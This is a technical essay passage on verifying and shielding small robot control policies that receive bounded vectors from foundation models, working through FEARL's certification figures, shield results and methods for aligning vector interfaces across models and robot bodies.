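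The experiments with DSRL, LPS and LP-DS measured success, reward and variety, but not harm. Simsir and Oguz write that their limit on the correction partly reduces the risk of unintended behaviour, and that real-world use still requires safety checks, monitoring and validation for each task. RL Token's actor has more freedom than a steering policy because it can depart from the VLA's proposal wherever the critic's estimate outweighs the penalty. On some tasks the actor became faster than expert human operators, so it probably learned movements that were not in the demonstrations.

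A bound on $w$ can't separate safe vectors from harmful ones, because a vector's effect depends on the situation. The same 32 numbers might produce a firm push that closes a drawer in one kitchen and traps somebody's fingers in another. To prevent the injury, a designer has to constrain the robot's action itself, based on what its sensors detect.

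## Proving the small policy safe for every possible vector

A designer might forbid a robot from driving forward while its range finder detects an obstacle within 20 centimetres. If a small policy chooses the action from only a few sensor readings and a bounded $z$, a computer can sometimes prove that the policy obeys this rule. The proof covers every permitted value of $z$, so it still holds if the foundation model mistakes the obstacle for a shadow or misunderstands the instruction. Existing tools can't analyse the foundation model in this way.

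### Proofs and counterexamples

To verify a neural network, an engineer specifies a set of inputs and an output that must never occur for any of them. A program called a verifier then searches for a counterexample, an input from the set that produces the forbidden output. It may find one, prove that none exists, or run out of time.

Ordinary testing gives much weaker assurance than a proof. *Verification-Guided Shielding for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Corsi, Amir and colleagues, 2024) describes more than 250 policies trained on Particle World, a simple simulated task in which a robot moves towards a target and avoids obstacles. The five best policies had no collisions in 100 random trials, but for each one a verifier found an input that would make it move into an obstacle. In further measurements without any protection, the five policies collided between 0.21 and 0.62 per cent of the time,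 which 100 trials can easily miss.

Some robotics papers use "verification" more loosely. In *Pre-VLA* (2026), for example, a network checks a robot's proposed actions before the robot carries them out. The network was trained on a PPO critic's estimates of future reward, which may be biased in unfamiliar situations. Such a check may prevent many mistakes, but it doesn't prove anything about untested inputs.

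### A proof with one sensor

Suppose a small policy receives the distance $s$, in metres, to the nearest obstacle ahead, and a vector $z$ that has just one number. The robot drives forward whenever this score is above 0:

$$f(s,z) = 2s - 0.5z - 1$$

The rule forbids driving forward when $s$ is between 0 and 0.2. The score rises with $s$ and falls with $z$, so its highest value in this danger zone comes from the largest $s$ and the smallest $z$. If $z$ must lie between −1 and 1, that value is

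$$f(0.2,-1) = 0.4 + 0.5 - 1 = -0.1$$

This is below 0, so one calculation proves the rule for every distance in the danger zone and every permitted $z$.

Without the bound, the rule fails. If $z = -2$, the score at 0.2 metres is 0.4 and the robot drives towards the obstacle. An unbounded $z$ would be acceptable only if it had no effect on the policy near obstacles or if its effect levelled off, and levelling off amounts to a bound inside the policy.

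Bounding $z$ doesn't guarantee that the rule holds, though. Suppose the policy gives $z$ a weight of 1 instead of 0.5. The score at $s=0.2$ and $z=-1$ is then $0.4 + 1 - 1 = 0.4$, so these inputs are a counterexample even though $z$ is within its range. The designer could retrain the policy to depend less on $z$ near obstacles, or restrict $z$ to values above −0.6, where the rule holds again. As with the Lipschitz limit on the action, whether the rule holds depends on both the range of $z$ and the policy's sensitivity to it.

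### Networks with hidden layers

The calculation was easy because the score changes at a constant rate with each input. Most networks contain units that bend the line, such as the common type that outputs $\max(0,x)$. Consider a policy with two of them:

$$f(z) = \max(0,z) + \max(0,-z) - 1.5$$

For $z$ between −1 and 1, each unit's output lies between 0 and 1, so the score can't exceed $1 + 1 - 1.5 = 0.5$. Working out limits through the network in this way is called bound propagation. Here the limit is above 0, so it doesn't prove the policy safe, although no input reaches it because the two units are never positive at the same time. The verifier can then use branch and bound, which here means splitting the range at 0 and repeating the calculation on each half. When $z$ is between 0 and 1, the second unit always outputs 0, so the score is at most −0.5. The other half gives the same limit,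 which completes the proof.

The number of pieces can be enormous, because a network with 64 such units could have up to $2^{64}$ combinations of active and inactive units. No known method avoids exponential growth in the worst case. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, still describe network verification as an open problem. The competition's winner, α,β-CROWN, combines bound propagation with branch and bound and runs on graphics processors.

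Many verification methods assume exact arithmetic, but a robot's computer rounds its numbers, and two computers may round differently. Ladner and colleagues therefore use a separate class for counterexamples that miss the forbidden output by no more than 0.0001, and these can't overrule another tool's proof. In the one-sensor example, the margin of 0.1 is far too large for rounding to matter, but a margin of a ten-millionth would be less reassuring.

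### How FEARL divides the policy

Corsi, Kim and Fox designed FEARL, which bounds its vectors with tanh, to make such proofs possible. Its small policy combines $z$ with readings from dedicated safety sensors and chooses from a short list of actions. In the version built on SmolVLA, the sensors supply 11 distances, and the policy has two 32-unit layers and only about 2,000 weights, compared with roughly 256 million in the foundation model.

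A FEARL rule has the form

$$s \in \mathcal{R} \;\Rightarrow\; \pi(s,z) \notin \mathcal{Y} \qquad \text{for every } z \in [-1,1]^d$$

$\mathcal{R}$ is a danger zone in the sensor readings, $\pi$ is the small policy, and $\mathcal{Y}$ is the set of actions forbidden in that zone. The camera image isn't part of the rule, so a misleading image can affect the action only by changing $z$, and the proof covers every $z$.

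The researchers tested FEARL in three simulated settings. In Playground, a disc moves around a flat arena, and the rules stop it moving towards an edge when it is already close. In Outdoor Navigation, a four-legged robot has similar rules for the edges of a 16-metre square, adjusted for the direction it faces. In Indoor Navigation, a wheeled robot can turn left, turn right or drive forward. It measures distance with lidar, a laser range finder, along 11 rays from left to right, each reading between 0 and 3 metres. It has five rules:

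| Rule | Applies when all these rays read 0.2 m or less | Forbidden actions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 to 3 (far left) | Turn left, forward |
| 2 | 4 and 5 (ahead, to the left) | Turn left, forward |
| 3 | 5 to 7 (ahead) | Forward |
| 4 | 7 and 8 (ahead, to the right) | Turn right, forward |
| 5 | 9 to 11 (far right) | Turn right, forward |

### Finding safe regions by sampling

A trained policy rarely satisfies its rules for every input, so a single yes-or-no answer isn't very useful. FEARL instead uses an extended version of ε-ProVe to look for the parts of the input space where the policy does satisfy them. *Enumerating Safe Regions in Deep Neural Networks with Provable Probabilistic Guarantees* (Marzari, Corsi and colleagues, 2023) introduced ε-ProVe.

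ε-ProVe begins with a box containing all the inputs of interest and runs the network on several thousand random points inside it. If every point obeys the rules, it declares the box safe. If every point breaks them, it declares the box unsafe. Otherwise it cuts the box in two and repeats the procedure on each part, until the boxes reach a minimum size. Any box still undecided at that stage doesn't count as safe.

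This is much faster than an exact count. For one small network with two inputs, ε-ProVe found in 0.4 seconds that at least 78.5 per cent of the space was safe, while an exact method took 234 minutes to arrive at 79.1 per cent. But ε-ProVe can overlook a small unsafe patch in a box that it declares safe. If a fraction $1-R$ of a box is unsafe, the chance that all $n$ random points miss it is $R^n$. FEARL's simulated tests used 3,500 points and a limit of 0.5 per cent, which gives

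$$0.995^{3500} \approx 0.000000024$$

or about 1 in 42 million for each box. The more boxes there are, the greater the chance of an error in at least one. By this formula, 3,500 points are enough for 99.99 per cent confidence in about 4,000 boxes at once.

FEARL's 0.5 per cent setting is the share of the certified region that may still be unsafe, and its 99.99 per cent setting is the intended confidence that the true share is no higher. Neither number is the probability of a crash. Marzari and colleagues checked all 252 boxes from one small network with an exact method and found violations in two. The violations covered 0.03 per cent of one box and 0.05 per cent of the other, below the 0.5 per cent that the guarantee allows.

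The remaining error matters more for $z$ than it might seem. Suppose the extended version samples $z$ in the same way as the sensor readings. In 16 dimensions, the vectors whose numbers are all more than 0.3 from zero fill only

$$0.7^{16} \approx 0.0033$$

or 0.33 per cent of the permitted region. Every one of these vectors could trigger a forbidden action without breaking the 0.5 per cent limit. They include the vectors that a badly saturated tanh adapter sends, with every number near −1 or 1. A proof based on sampling can thus be weakest for the vectors the small policy receives most often. Exact verification has no such gap, since it would have to check the corners too.

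In earlier work, Corsi and colleagues dealt with this problem by running Marabou, an exact verifier, on the boxes that ε-ProVe had declared safe. In Particle World, where the network had two hidden layers of 16 units, this took about two hours per policy on a computing cluster, while ε-ProVe took four to eight minutes. They skipped the exact check for a harder navigation task. The FEARL results also come from ε-ProVe, so "certified" means safe to within the stated error.

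### Adding a shield

The robot also needs protection outside the certified region. A shield is a program that checks the policy's action against the rules and replaces a forbidden action with a permitted one. Verification-guided shielding activates the shield only when the inputs fall outside the certified region.

Corsi and colleagues introduced this arrangement because a permanently active shield made their Particle World policies 31 to 40 times slower. Activating it only where needed reduced the slowdown to between 13 and 22 times. Their shield had to process 1,000 logical formulas.

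The table gives the FEARL results. Success and violations are percentages, listed first without the shield and then with it. The last column shows the percentage of steps at which the shield replaced an action.

| Setting | Safety readings | Numbers in $z$ | Certified volume | Verification time | Success | Violations | Steps changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Playground | 2 | 64 | 99.4% | 23 s | 100 → 100 | 0 → 0 | 0.09 |
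| Indoor, custom model | 11 | 12 | 78.9% | 25 min | 73.1 → 71.3 | 1.3 → 0 | 0.12 |
| Indoor, SmolVLA | 11 | 16 | 91.2% | 45 min | 80.1 → 68.2 | 2.7 → 0 | 1.13 |
| Outdoor | 3 | 128 | 82.7% | 55 min | 89.6 → 87.2 | 1.6 → 0 | 0.74 |

The shield removed all the violations in these tests, and in three of the settings it lowered the success rate little or not at all. With SmolVLA, it prevented violations in 2.7 per cent of attempts but lowered the success rate by 11.9 percentage points, so it must also have made some attempts fail that would have succeeded without a violation. It changed only about one action in 90, but an attempt can last 500 steps, enough for five or six changes.

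One possible explanation for the drop is a loop, in which the shield turns the robot away from a wall and the policy turns it back until time runs out. In *Realizable Continuous-Space Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Kim, Corsi and colleagues (2024) gave their shield a rule against returning to recently visited places to try to raise the success rate. The FEARL results don't show whether loops caused this drop.

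FEARL's shield may also make the certified region unnecessary. Checking five rules against 11 distances takes a few comparisons, far less computation than running the policy. A shield that was always active would enforce the same rules without the 0.5 per cent error, even if $z$ were unbounded. *Towards Safe Robot Foundation Models* (Tölle, Gruner and colleagues, 2025) proposes a safety layer of this general kind, which limits the actions of any robot policy and doesn't require the policy to be small enough for a verifier to analyse.

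Certification shows the designer in advance where the shield might interfere, and its counterexamples can help improve the policy. It also saves significant computing time when the rules are as elaborate as the 1,000 formulas in Particle World. But for FEARL's short lists of rules, leaving the shield on would be safer.

### Eighteen attempts on a real robot

The researchers also tested a version of the indoor policy on a real Hello Robot Stretch 2, in a space of about 2.5 by 1.8 metres. This version had no overhead view of the room, and ε-ProVe certified 77.1 per cent of its input domain. To limit computation, they used 100 random points per box, and they reported 97.6 per cent confidence. The original formula would give 39 per cent for a single box with 100 points and the same 0.5 per cent limit, so the reported figure must come from a different calculation.

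With the shield, the robot reached its goal in 11 of 18 attempts (61.1 per cent) and never collided. Without it, the robot succeeded equally often but collided in 5 of 18 attempts (27.8 per cent). If the shield made no difference, a gap this large would occur by chance about one time in 22, so the result is reasonably good evidence that the shield reduced collisions.

It is much weaker evidence about how often a shielded robot would collide. If the true collision rate per attempt is $p$, the chance of no collisions in 18 attempts is $(1-p)^{18}$. Setting this to 5 per cent gives

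$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/18} \approx 0.15$$

The result is therefore compatible, at 95 per cent confidence, with a true rate of up to about 15 per cent. The rules and the shield give some reason to expect a lower rate, but only to the extent that the sensors and the rules are adequate.

The shield on the real robot changed 7.8 per cent of actions, compared with 0.12 and 1.13 per cent in the two indoor simulations, so the real robot evidently came close to obstacles much more often. The position tracker once gave a wrong location, and the robot lost its way but still avoided obstacles, as designed, because the indoor rules depend only on the lidar. The outdoor rules depend on the robot's position and heading, so the same fault there could make the shield allow a step over the edge.

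### What the certified percentage measures

We can interpret a certified volume of 78.9 per cent only if we know which set of inputs makes up the 100 per cent. The figure does not necessarily mean that the policy is safe in about four situations out of five.

Indoors, rules 1, 3 and 5 each apply when three rays all read 0.2 metres or less, out of a maximum of 3 metres. Rules 2 and 4 each need only two such rays. If we choose every reading at random from its full range, the chance that any rule applies is at most

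$$3\left(\frac{0.2}{3}\right)^3 + 2\left(\frac{0.2}{3}\right)^2 \approx 0.0098$$

or about 1 per cent. In the other 99 per cent of the sensor space, nothing is forbidden. A robot that always drove forward would obey all five rules there.

Corsi, Kim and Fox seem to calculate the certified percentage over the whole sensor space, because they describe the certified volume as a share of the input domain and treat the rest as the only region where the shield can change the policy's behaviour. Marzari and colleagues calculate their percentages within the domain of the rule, which here would mean the danger zones alone. If Corsi, Kim and Fox did the same, the custom policy would lack certification in about a fifth of dangerous situations.

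If so, most of the uncertified 21.1 per cent contains no danger zone, and the verifier didn't cut the boxes finely enough to separate safe readings from dangerous ones. The limit of 20 successive cuts makes this plausible. Spread evenly over 11 rays, 20 cuts would leave most rays divided into stretches of 0.75 metres, nearly four times the rules' threshold. Boxes of that width that touch a danger zone fill about 16 per cent of the sensor space. The whole-space reading is therefore more likely, though not certain. On that reading, the gap between 78.9 per cent for the custom model and 91.2 per cent for SmolVLA needn't reflect any difference in caution.

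The permitted error also looks larger on this reading. Half a per cent of a certified region that fills 78.9 per cent of the space is about 0.39 per cent of the whole. The danger zones together fill 0.98 per cent, so the guarantee would allow the policy to break the rules in up to two-fifths of their combined volume. Rule 1's danger zone fills 1/3,375 of the space. If a policy broke rule 1 throughout that zone and obeyed all the others, 3,500 random points would miss the zone about 35 per cent of the time, and ε-ProVe would then declare the whole space safe without making a cut. A designer can avoid this by starting the search inside each danger zone.

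### How often the robot visits dangerous inputs

Volume is also different from frequency. A robot in a small room spends much of its time near walls, however little of the sensor space such readings occupy. Corsi, Kim and Fox allow for this in a bound on how often a forbidden action could occur inside the certified region:

$$\beta \;\le\; \bar d \times \rho \times \mu$$

Here $\beta$ is that frequency, $\rho$ is the permitted error of 0.005 and $\mu$ is the certified volume. The factor $\bar d$ is the highest density of visits anywhere in the space, relative to the density for a robot that visits all parts equally. For that robot, $\bar d = 1$, and the custom indoor policy's bound is about 0.4 per cent.

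Real behaviour is more concentrated. If every ray's reading stayed within one half of its range, the robot would be using only $1/2^{11}$ of the sensor space, and $\bar d$ would be at least 2,048. The bound would then be

$$2048 \times 0.005 \times 0.789 \approx 8.1$$

A frequency can't exceed 1, so this bound rules out nothing. In a fixed room the problem is worse, because three numbers, the robot's position and heading, determine all 11 readings. The possible readings therefore have zero volume in 11-dimensional space, and $\bar d$ has no finite value. Sensor noise spreads them out slightly, but not enough to make the bound useful.

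The researchers give a similar bound on how much the shield can reduce the reward. It multiplies the number of steps by the density, the uncertified volume and the size of the reward. For the custom indoor policy, the bound would be $500 \times 0.211 \approx 105$ even if visits were evenly spread and the maximum reward were 1. A perfect attempt earns less than 1 in total, so the measured success rates are the only useful evidence of how much the shield reduces the reward.

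An exact proof would make the first bound much stronger, because with $\rho = 0$ the product is zero however often the robot visits a particular spot. The second bound wouldn't improve, since the shield could still act anywhere outside the certified region.

### When every action is forbidden

A shield needs at least one permitted action to choose. Indoors, rule 1 forbids turning left and driving forward, while rule 5 forbids turning right and driving forward. If obstacles are close on both sides, the two rules together forbid all three of the robot's actions. No policy can obey both rules in this position, so no verifier can certify one.

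Rules 2 and 4 produce the same conflict in a more ordinary place. The rays are 18 degrees apart, so when the robot faces a flat wall from less than about 16 centimetres, rays 4, 5, 7 and 8 all read under 0.2 metres. The rules then forbid the robot from driving forward or turning away. Rule 3 forbids driving forward within about 19 centimetres of the wall, but one step covers up to 6.3 centimetres, so a robot that starts a permitted step at 20 centimetres can finish it at 14. Turning on the spot beside a wall breaks a rule without hitting anything, which may be why the tests could still end without collisions.

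Kim and colleagues had studied this problem before FEARL. Their shields must pass a check called realizability before anybody uses them:

$$\text{for every sensor reading } s, \text{ there is an action } a \text{ that satisfies all the rules}$$

Their full version also accounts for the shield's record of earlier steps. If the check fails, the designer has to change the rules or the robot. For the FEARL indoor robot, the designer could add an action for stopping or backing away, or change rules 2 and 4 to allow turns. The check concerns only the rules and the available actions, so a designer can run it without looking at the small policy or $z$.

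### Vectors that never occur

The proof has to hold for every $z$ in the box, including many that the foundation model would never send. In the custom indoor model, for example, three of the 12 numbers mark the robot's target, with a 1 for the chosen target and 0 for the others. The box also contains vectors that choose all three targets at once, or that give a position in the middle of the room while the lidar detects a wall. If the policy responds dangerously to one of these, the verifier does not certify it.

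This makes the proof stricter than ordinary use requires. In the one-sensor example with a weight of 1, the rule failed only for $z$ below −0.6. If the foundation model never sent such a value near an obstacle, the policy would be safe in practice but would still fail verification. Verifying only the vectors that occurred in training would not be enough, because the foundation model could send a different one in an unfamiliar room, where the proof matters most. The designer can instead verify a smaller range that the system enforces, for example by clipping $z$ at −0.6.

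Requiring the small policy to be safe for every $z$ also prevents the foundation model from making legitimate exceptions. A robot fetching a cup has to touch it, so the robot can't complete the task if a rule forbids its hand to move within 2 centimetres of any object. The designer might want $z$ to lift the ban when the object ahead is the cup, but the safety sensors measure only distance, so the small policy would have to rely on $z$ to identify the object. If the foundation model mistook somebody's fingers for the cup, it could lift the ban for them too. The exception would need its own sensor, such as one that measures contact force so that the force can be limited.

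### Harm outside the rules

Even a policy that obeys every rule can cause harm if the rules miss a danger. Indoors, rule 3 applies only when all three central rays detect something within 0.2 metres. A flat-faced chair leg 4 centimetres wide and straight ahead would block all three only from about 6 centimetres away, roughly the length of one step. Corsi and colleagues acknowledge a similar problem in their earlier work, where the policy cannot detect an obstacle between two lidar rays, so the robot can collide while satisfying every requirement.

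Processing sensor readings can also hide obstacles. On the real robot, a ray with no valid reading is assigned the maximum value of 3 metres, so if a surface reflects too little light back to the lidar, the policy and the shield both treat the way as open. The rules also don't account for moving obstacles. A person walking at 1.4 metres per second covers 35 centimetres during one quarter-second step of the indoor robot, and could cross the whole danger zone between two checks.

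In the other two settings, the safety sensors provide only the robot's own position and, outdoors, its heading. Playground contains obstacles, but its rules cover only the edges of the arena. The outdoor rules likewise don't cover a pedestrian in the middle of the square. Corsi, Kim and Fox note that their method doesn't handle requirements that depend on understanding a scene, such as not putting a glass cup near the edge of a table.

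*Modular Safety Guardrails Are Necessary for Foundation-Model-Enabled Robots in the Real World* (Kim, Chen et al., 2026) divides robot safety into three parts. Action safety means the robot's movements respect physical constraints, decision safety means its choices suit the situation, and human-centred safety means it conforms to people's intentions and expectations. FEARL's proofs concern action safety. The foundation model still chooses the goal, so the robot could keep the required distance from every obstacle while fetching a knife for a child who asked for a cup.

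## Testing and replacing each part separately

FEARL's proofs cover every vector in the permitted range, so they stay valid if a designer replaces the foundation model with another that sends vectors of the same dimension within that range. The robot would still obey its rules about obstacles, but it might no longer fetch the cup, because the new model's vectors may not mean what the old model's did.

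### What the two parts must agree on

To swap either part, an engineer needs a specification that gives the vector's dimension, its permitted range, its update rate and the behaviour that each vector should produce. A wrong dimension shows up at once because the vector won't fit the small network's first layer. A short program can check the range and a timer can check the rate, but the vector alone doesn't show whether its meaning is wrong.

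Suppose a small policy was trained with foundation model A, which sends two numbers between −1 and 1, eight times a second. The policy reaches forward in proportion to the first number and to the left in proportion to the second. Model B sends two numbers in the same range at the same rate, but its training happened to rotate the axes by a quarter turn:

$$z_B = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & -1 \\ 1 & 0 \end{pmatrix} z_A$$

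| Position of the cup | Model A sends | Model B sends | The policy's response to B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ahead | (0.8, 0) | (0, 0.8) | Reaches left |
| To the left | (0, 0.8) | (−0.8, 0) | Pulls back |

Every vector from model B passes the checks on dimension, range and rate. A rotation preserves lengths and distances, so the two models' vectors also have the same average length and the same distances between vectors for different scenes. Model B fails only because it was trained with a different policy.

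The same thing happens between full-sized systems. *CrossBFM* (Do, Phuong and colleagues, 2026) reports that separately trained humanoid controllers develop vector spaces with similar geometry, but the same point produces different behaviours in each.

### Giving two models the same coordinates

The most direct remedy is to have one frozen network define the vectors for every source of commands. Each source either passes through that network or learns to reproduce its output. In LCLA, that network was the frozen policy, and adapters for three vision-language models all learned to produce its vectors.

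If two models already exist, an engineer can show both of them the same scenes and fit an adapter $M$ that translates one set of vectors into the other:

$$\min_M \sum_j \lVert M z_B^{(j)} - z_A^{(j)} \rVert^2$$

In the two-number example, the engineer can find the angle from a single scene if they know that the difference is a rotation. A general linear map between two 256-number vectors has 65,536 weights. Each scene supplies 256 equations, so the engineer needs at least 256 scenes, and more if the vectors are noisy.

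A third remedy replaces the coordinates with comparisons. The engineers choose some reference scenes, and each model computes its own vector $a_i$ for each of them. For a new scene with vector $z$, the model then sends the cosines of the angles between $z$ and the references:

$$c_i = \frac{z \cdot a_i}{\lVert z \rVert\,\lVert a_i \rVert}$$

Rotating the axes turns $z$ and $a_i$ together and leaves the angle between them unchanged. With the two rows of the table as references and the cup ahead and to the left, model A has the vector (0.6, 0.6) and model B has (−0.6, 0.6), but both send the cosines (0.71, 0.71). A small policy trained on such cosines could work with either model without further training, which researchers call zero-shot stitching. The cosines are also always bounded between −1 and 1, and the number of references sets the dimension.

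The cosines discard the length of $z$, so they can't distinguish a near cup from a far one if only the length encodes distance. The two models' cosines also match exactly only if their spaces differ by a rotation, a reflection or an overall scale. If model A encodes a mug and a glass almost identically and model B doesn't, the models' cosines will differ whatever references the engineers choose.

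### One controller with several sources of commands

SONIC, a humanoid controller from NVIDIA, is the strongest demonstration that several sources can share one bounded vector. Luo, Yuan and colleagues (2025) trained it with PPO to reproduce 611 hours of recorded human movement on a simulated Unitree G1. Its three encoders accept different descriptions of a movement: the robot's joint angles, a human body's pose, or the positions of a person's head and hands combined with leg motion for the robot. Each encoder outputs 64 numbers, each rounded to one of 32 levels. A single control network uses these numbers and the robot's body readings to set targets for 29 joints 50 times a second.

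The encoders could produce different vectors for the same movement, so training adds a penalty when they do. It adds another if a vector changes when the system decodes it into a robot movement and encodes it again. The encoders' outputs diverged eight times as much without these penalties. After training with both penalties, the controller followed more than 99 per cent of unfamiliar movements in simulation, whichever encoder supplied the vector.

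A vector of 64 numbers, each with 32 possible levels, carries at most $64 \times 5 = 320$ bits. The researchers also tried smaller vectors and measured the average position error of the robot's body parts on unfamiliar movements.

| Numbers in the vector | Levels per number | Bits | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 16 | 128 | 35.7 mm |
| 32 | 32 | 160 | 30.3 mm |
| 64 | 16 | 256 | 29.7 mm |
| 64 | 32 | 320 | 27.5 mm |

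Luo and colleagues conclude that the number of coordinates matters more than the number of levels. Doubling the coordinates reduced the error slightly more than doubling the levels did (6.0 mm against 5.4 mm), but it added 128 bits instead of 32. When bits are limited, adding levels looks like the better choice. Each figure comes from a single evaluation, so the 0.6 mm difference may be due to chance.

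The researchers connected a foundation model by fine-tuning GR00T N1.5, a VLA, on recordings of people operating the robot remotely. It averaged 75 per cent success over five real-world tasks, with 10 to 20 trials per task or object. In the easiest task, putting an apple on a plate, the VLA used a simpler interface instead of the 64-number vector, specifying the head, wrists, waist height and a walking command. The other four tasks averaged 71 per cent. Three of them had only 10 trials each, and 7 successes in 10 are compatible with a true success rate anywhere from 35 to 93 per cent.

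They also trained the VLA to output explicit human body poses instead of SONIC's vectors.

| Task | Trials | SONIC's vectors | Explicit poses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pick up a carrot | 20 | 75% | 60% |
| Open a bin with a foot pedal | 10 | 70% | 20% |
| Put a can in the bin | 10 | 60% | 0% |

The gap on the carrot could be due to chance, but the gap on the can probably isn't. Luo and colleagues attribute the advantage to a compact, low-dimensional vector, but dimension can't explain much of it, because the VLA had to predict 78 numbers in one case and 81 in the other, including the hand joints. The rounding and the way the vectors organise movement are likelier reasons. A small error in a learned vector may still produce a coordinated step, while a similar error in an explicit pose can result in a pose that no robot could balance in.

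Adding a new source still takes work. GR00T N1.5 needed between 200 and 3,900 demonstrations per task to learn which vectors to send. The VLA would probably have to learn this again if somebody retrained SONIC from scratch, because joint training doesn't ensure that the vectors mean the same thing each time.

### Commands given as motions, goals or rewards

BFM-Zero defines its vectors more systematically, so an engineer can calculate the right one for many tasks without further training. It is a single policy for the Unitree G1 that takes a vector of 256 numbers, on a sphere of radius 16, as its command. Li, Luo and colleagues (2025) trained it in simulation to produce many behaviours without a specific task, while keeping its movement style close to recorded human motion.

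Two further networks give the vectors their meaning. The backward network $B$ turns any state of the robot's body into a vector. The forward network $F$ takes the current state, an action and a command $z$. Training adjusts both so that $F(s,a,z) \cdot B(s')$ estimates how often the robot will visit state $s'$ if it takes action $a$ and then follows command $z$, with later visits counting for less. Multiplying these visits by a reward $r(s')$ and averaging over states gives the total reward to expect:

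$$Q_r(s,a) \approx F(s,a,z) \cdot z_r \qquad\text{where}\qquad z_r = \mathbb{E}\big[B(s')\,r(s')\big]$$

The policy learns to choose the action that maximises $F(s,a,z) \cdot z$, so sending $z_r$ as the command produces behaviour that approximately maximises the reward. If the reward is 1 whenever a hand is above the shoulder and 0 otherwise, $z_r$ points towards the sum of the vectors for all raised-hand states. For a goal pose, the command is $B$ of that pose, and for a motion it is the sum of $B$ over the next few frames. Each command is then scaled to radius 16.

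A foundation model could use any of these routes by writing a reward function, choosing a target pose or generating a motion, and $B$ would supply the vector. But as *Latent Jacobian Steer* (Swaminathan, Sood and colleagues, 2026) points out, $B$ takes only the robot's body as input, not the objects around it. $B$ therefore can't translate a reward for "fetch the cup", and the foundation model would first have to turn the task into a series of body movements.

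### Carrying the vectors to another robot

Do and colleagues estimate that training a second BFM-Zero for a different humanoid would take another 100 or more GPU-hours. Its vectors would also be unrelated to the first robot's. CrossBFM keeps the vectors of the first robot, the G1, and trains other robots to use them. Standard software adapts each recorded human motion to every robot's proportions, so at any moment in a recording, all the robots are performing their own versions of the same movement. The G1's vector for that moment can therefore serve as the training target for the others.

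Do and colleagues trained one encoder on three other humanoids, called M3, T1 and N1. Its input is the same 163 numbers for every robot, with markers for any joints the robot lacks, and it learns to output a vector in the same direction as the G1's. This took less than one GPU-hour. The vectors keep their meaning across robots, but the policies don't transfer, so each robot needed a new policy, trained by PPO to act on these vectors. Each policy took just under ten GPU-hours. All three robots together took about 31 GPU-hours, compared with at least 300 for three separate models.

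The new policies followed motions almost as well as policies that received the exact joint angles. Average joint errors were roughly 8 to 12 degrees, and the new policies' errors were at most 0.025 radians (1.4 degrees) higher. Reward commands carried over less well. When the researchers sent the three robots vectors calculated for the G1, the average reward was 0.183 on a scale from 0 to 1. It was 0.431 with vectors recalculated from each robot's own movements, with target heights adjusted to its size. A vector for holding the G1's hands a metre up may require something a shorter robot can't do, even if both robots use the same coordinates.

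The researchers tested the encoder on an unfamiliar robot by training it on two of the three robots and using it to command the third. The third robot's policy had already learned to use the shared vectors, so this tested a new source of commands for an existing policy. The last column shows how far the encoder reduced the joint error from its level with random vectors towards its level with an encoder trained on all three robots.

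| Robot left out | Cosine with the correct vector | Joint error (radians) | With all three in training | With random vectors | Gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| M3 | 0.63 | 0.183 | 0.165 | 0.337 | 89% |
| N1 | 0.59 | 0.224 | 0.137 | 0.332 | 56% |
| T1 | 0.25 | 0.289 | 0.168 | 0.306 | 13% |

M3 and N1 have similar bodies, while T1 is built differently. Results from only three robots are weak evidence for a general rule about similarity, but the T1 result shows that a shared vector space doesn't make all robots interchangeable.

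### Does a task vector contain the body it came from?

*CrossBFM* assumes that a continuous vector can describe a behaviour well enough for several bodies to use it. *A Morphology-Invariant Symbolic Interface Enables Multi-Step Policy Transfer Across Robot Bodies*, a July 2026 preprint that has not been peer reviewed, argues that any continuous task vector informative enough for control also encodes the body it came from. It recommends a coarse, symbolic interface instead. The argument for the general claim about continuous vectors is in a companion paper, and the preprint's own experiments test a narrower claim.

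In those experiments, simulated robot arms had to touch up to four targets in order. After transfer to a different arm, a policy that had to infer the next target succeeded in only 1.8 per cent of attempts with two to four targets, while a policy that received the next target from a plan succeeded in 59.0 per cent. But a single network that received the same information from the simulator did equally well. The result shows how useful it is to know which step comes next, but provides little evidence about continuous vectors.

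A more relevant comparison tested three formats for sending the next target's position. The success rate was 59.0 per cent with the target's coordinates relative to the arm's tip, about 48 per cent with a choice among 78 tokens, and 10.2 per cent with a learned code built from eight reference vectors. The learned code carried only about three bits, too few to place the arm accurately, and according to the preprint, its failure doesn't rule out continuous interfaces in general. The coordinates are also a continuous vector, but unlike the learned code, they are precise and have an agreed meaning.

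Even if the general claim is right, a vector that reveals which robot produced it can still work on another robot. CrossBFM's encoder gave different robots similar vectors for the same moment of a motion, with cosine similarities between 0.94 and 0.97. A classifier might still be able to identify the robot from the remaining difference, but the policies worked. The poor results for T1 and for reward vectors copied from the G1 are better reasons for caution, because they measure how well the vectors work.

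### Correcting the vector after deployment

A policy may have to control the same robot under changed conditions, such as a slippery floor or worn motors. Retraining the policy would invalidate the tests already done on it. *Latent Adaptation of Foundation Policies for Sim-to-Real Transfer* (Da, Kutralingam and colleagues, 2026) presents Found-adapt, a method that leaves the policy unchanged and corrects its vector instead.

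Their policy comes with a frozen encoder $\phi$ that turns each state into a point, and it moves the robot in whatever direction $z$ indicates in that space. To find the vector for a task, the method looks for the direction in which progress best predicts reward. It combines old data from the simulator with a small amount of new data from the target environment:

$$\min_z \;\lVert \Phi_{\text{sim}} z - r_{\text{sim}} \rVert^2 + \lambda \lVert \Phi_{\text{new}} z - r_{\text{new}} \rVert^2$$

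Each row of $\Phi$ is the change in $\phi$ over one step, and $r$ holds the rewards for those steps. A weight $\lambda$ above 1 makes new measurements count more than old ones. A small adapter then refines the result using a summary of the states the robot has visited in the new environment, and the method rescales the vector to a fixed length.

Da and colleagues report better transfer on several locomotion tasks. The approach has two built-in limits. The new data must include rewards, so something has to measure how well the robot is doing on the slippery floor. The correction can also only choose among gaits the policy has already learned.

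The correction also complicates the interface because it changes the foundation model's vector on its way to the policy, and the change depends on the floor. Engineers who later replace the foundation model need to know whether their specification applies to the vector before or after the correction.

### Testing the small policy alone

A bounded interface lets engineers test the small policy without running the foundation model. They can generate vectors from the permitted set, send them to the policy in simulations with many different starting positions, and count falls, collisions and excessive joint speeds. The tests should include abrupt changes from one vector to another, since a new foundation model may switch more suddenly than the old one. A formal proof can cover the whole permitted set for a policy with few inputs, but humanoid controllers are currently far too large for that.

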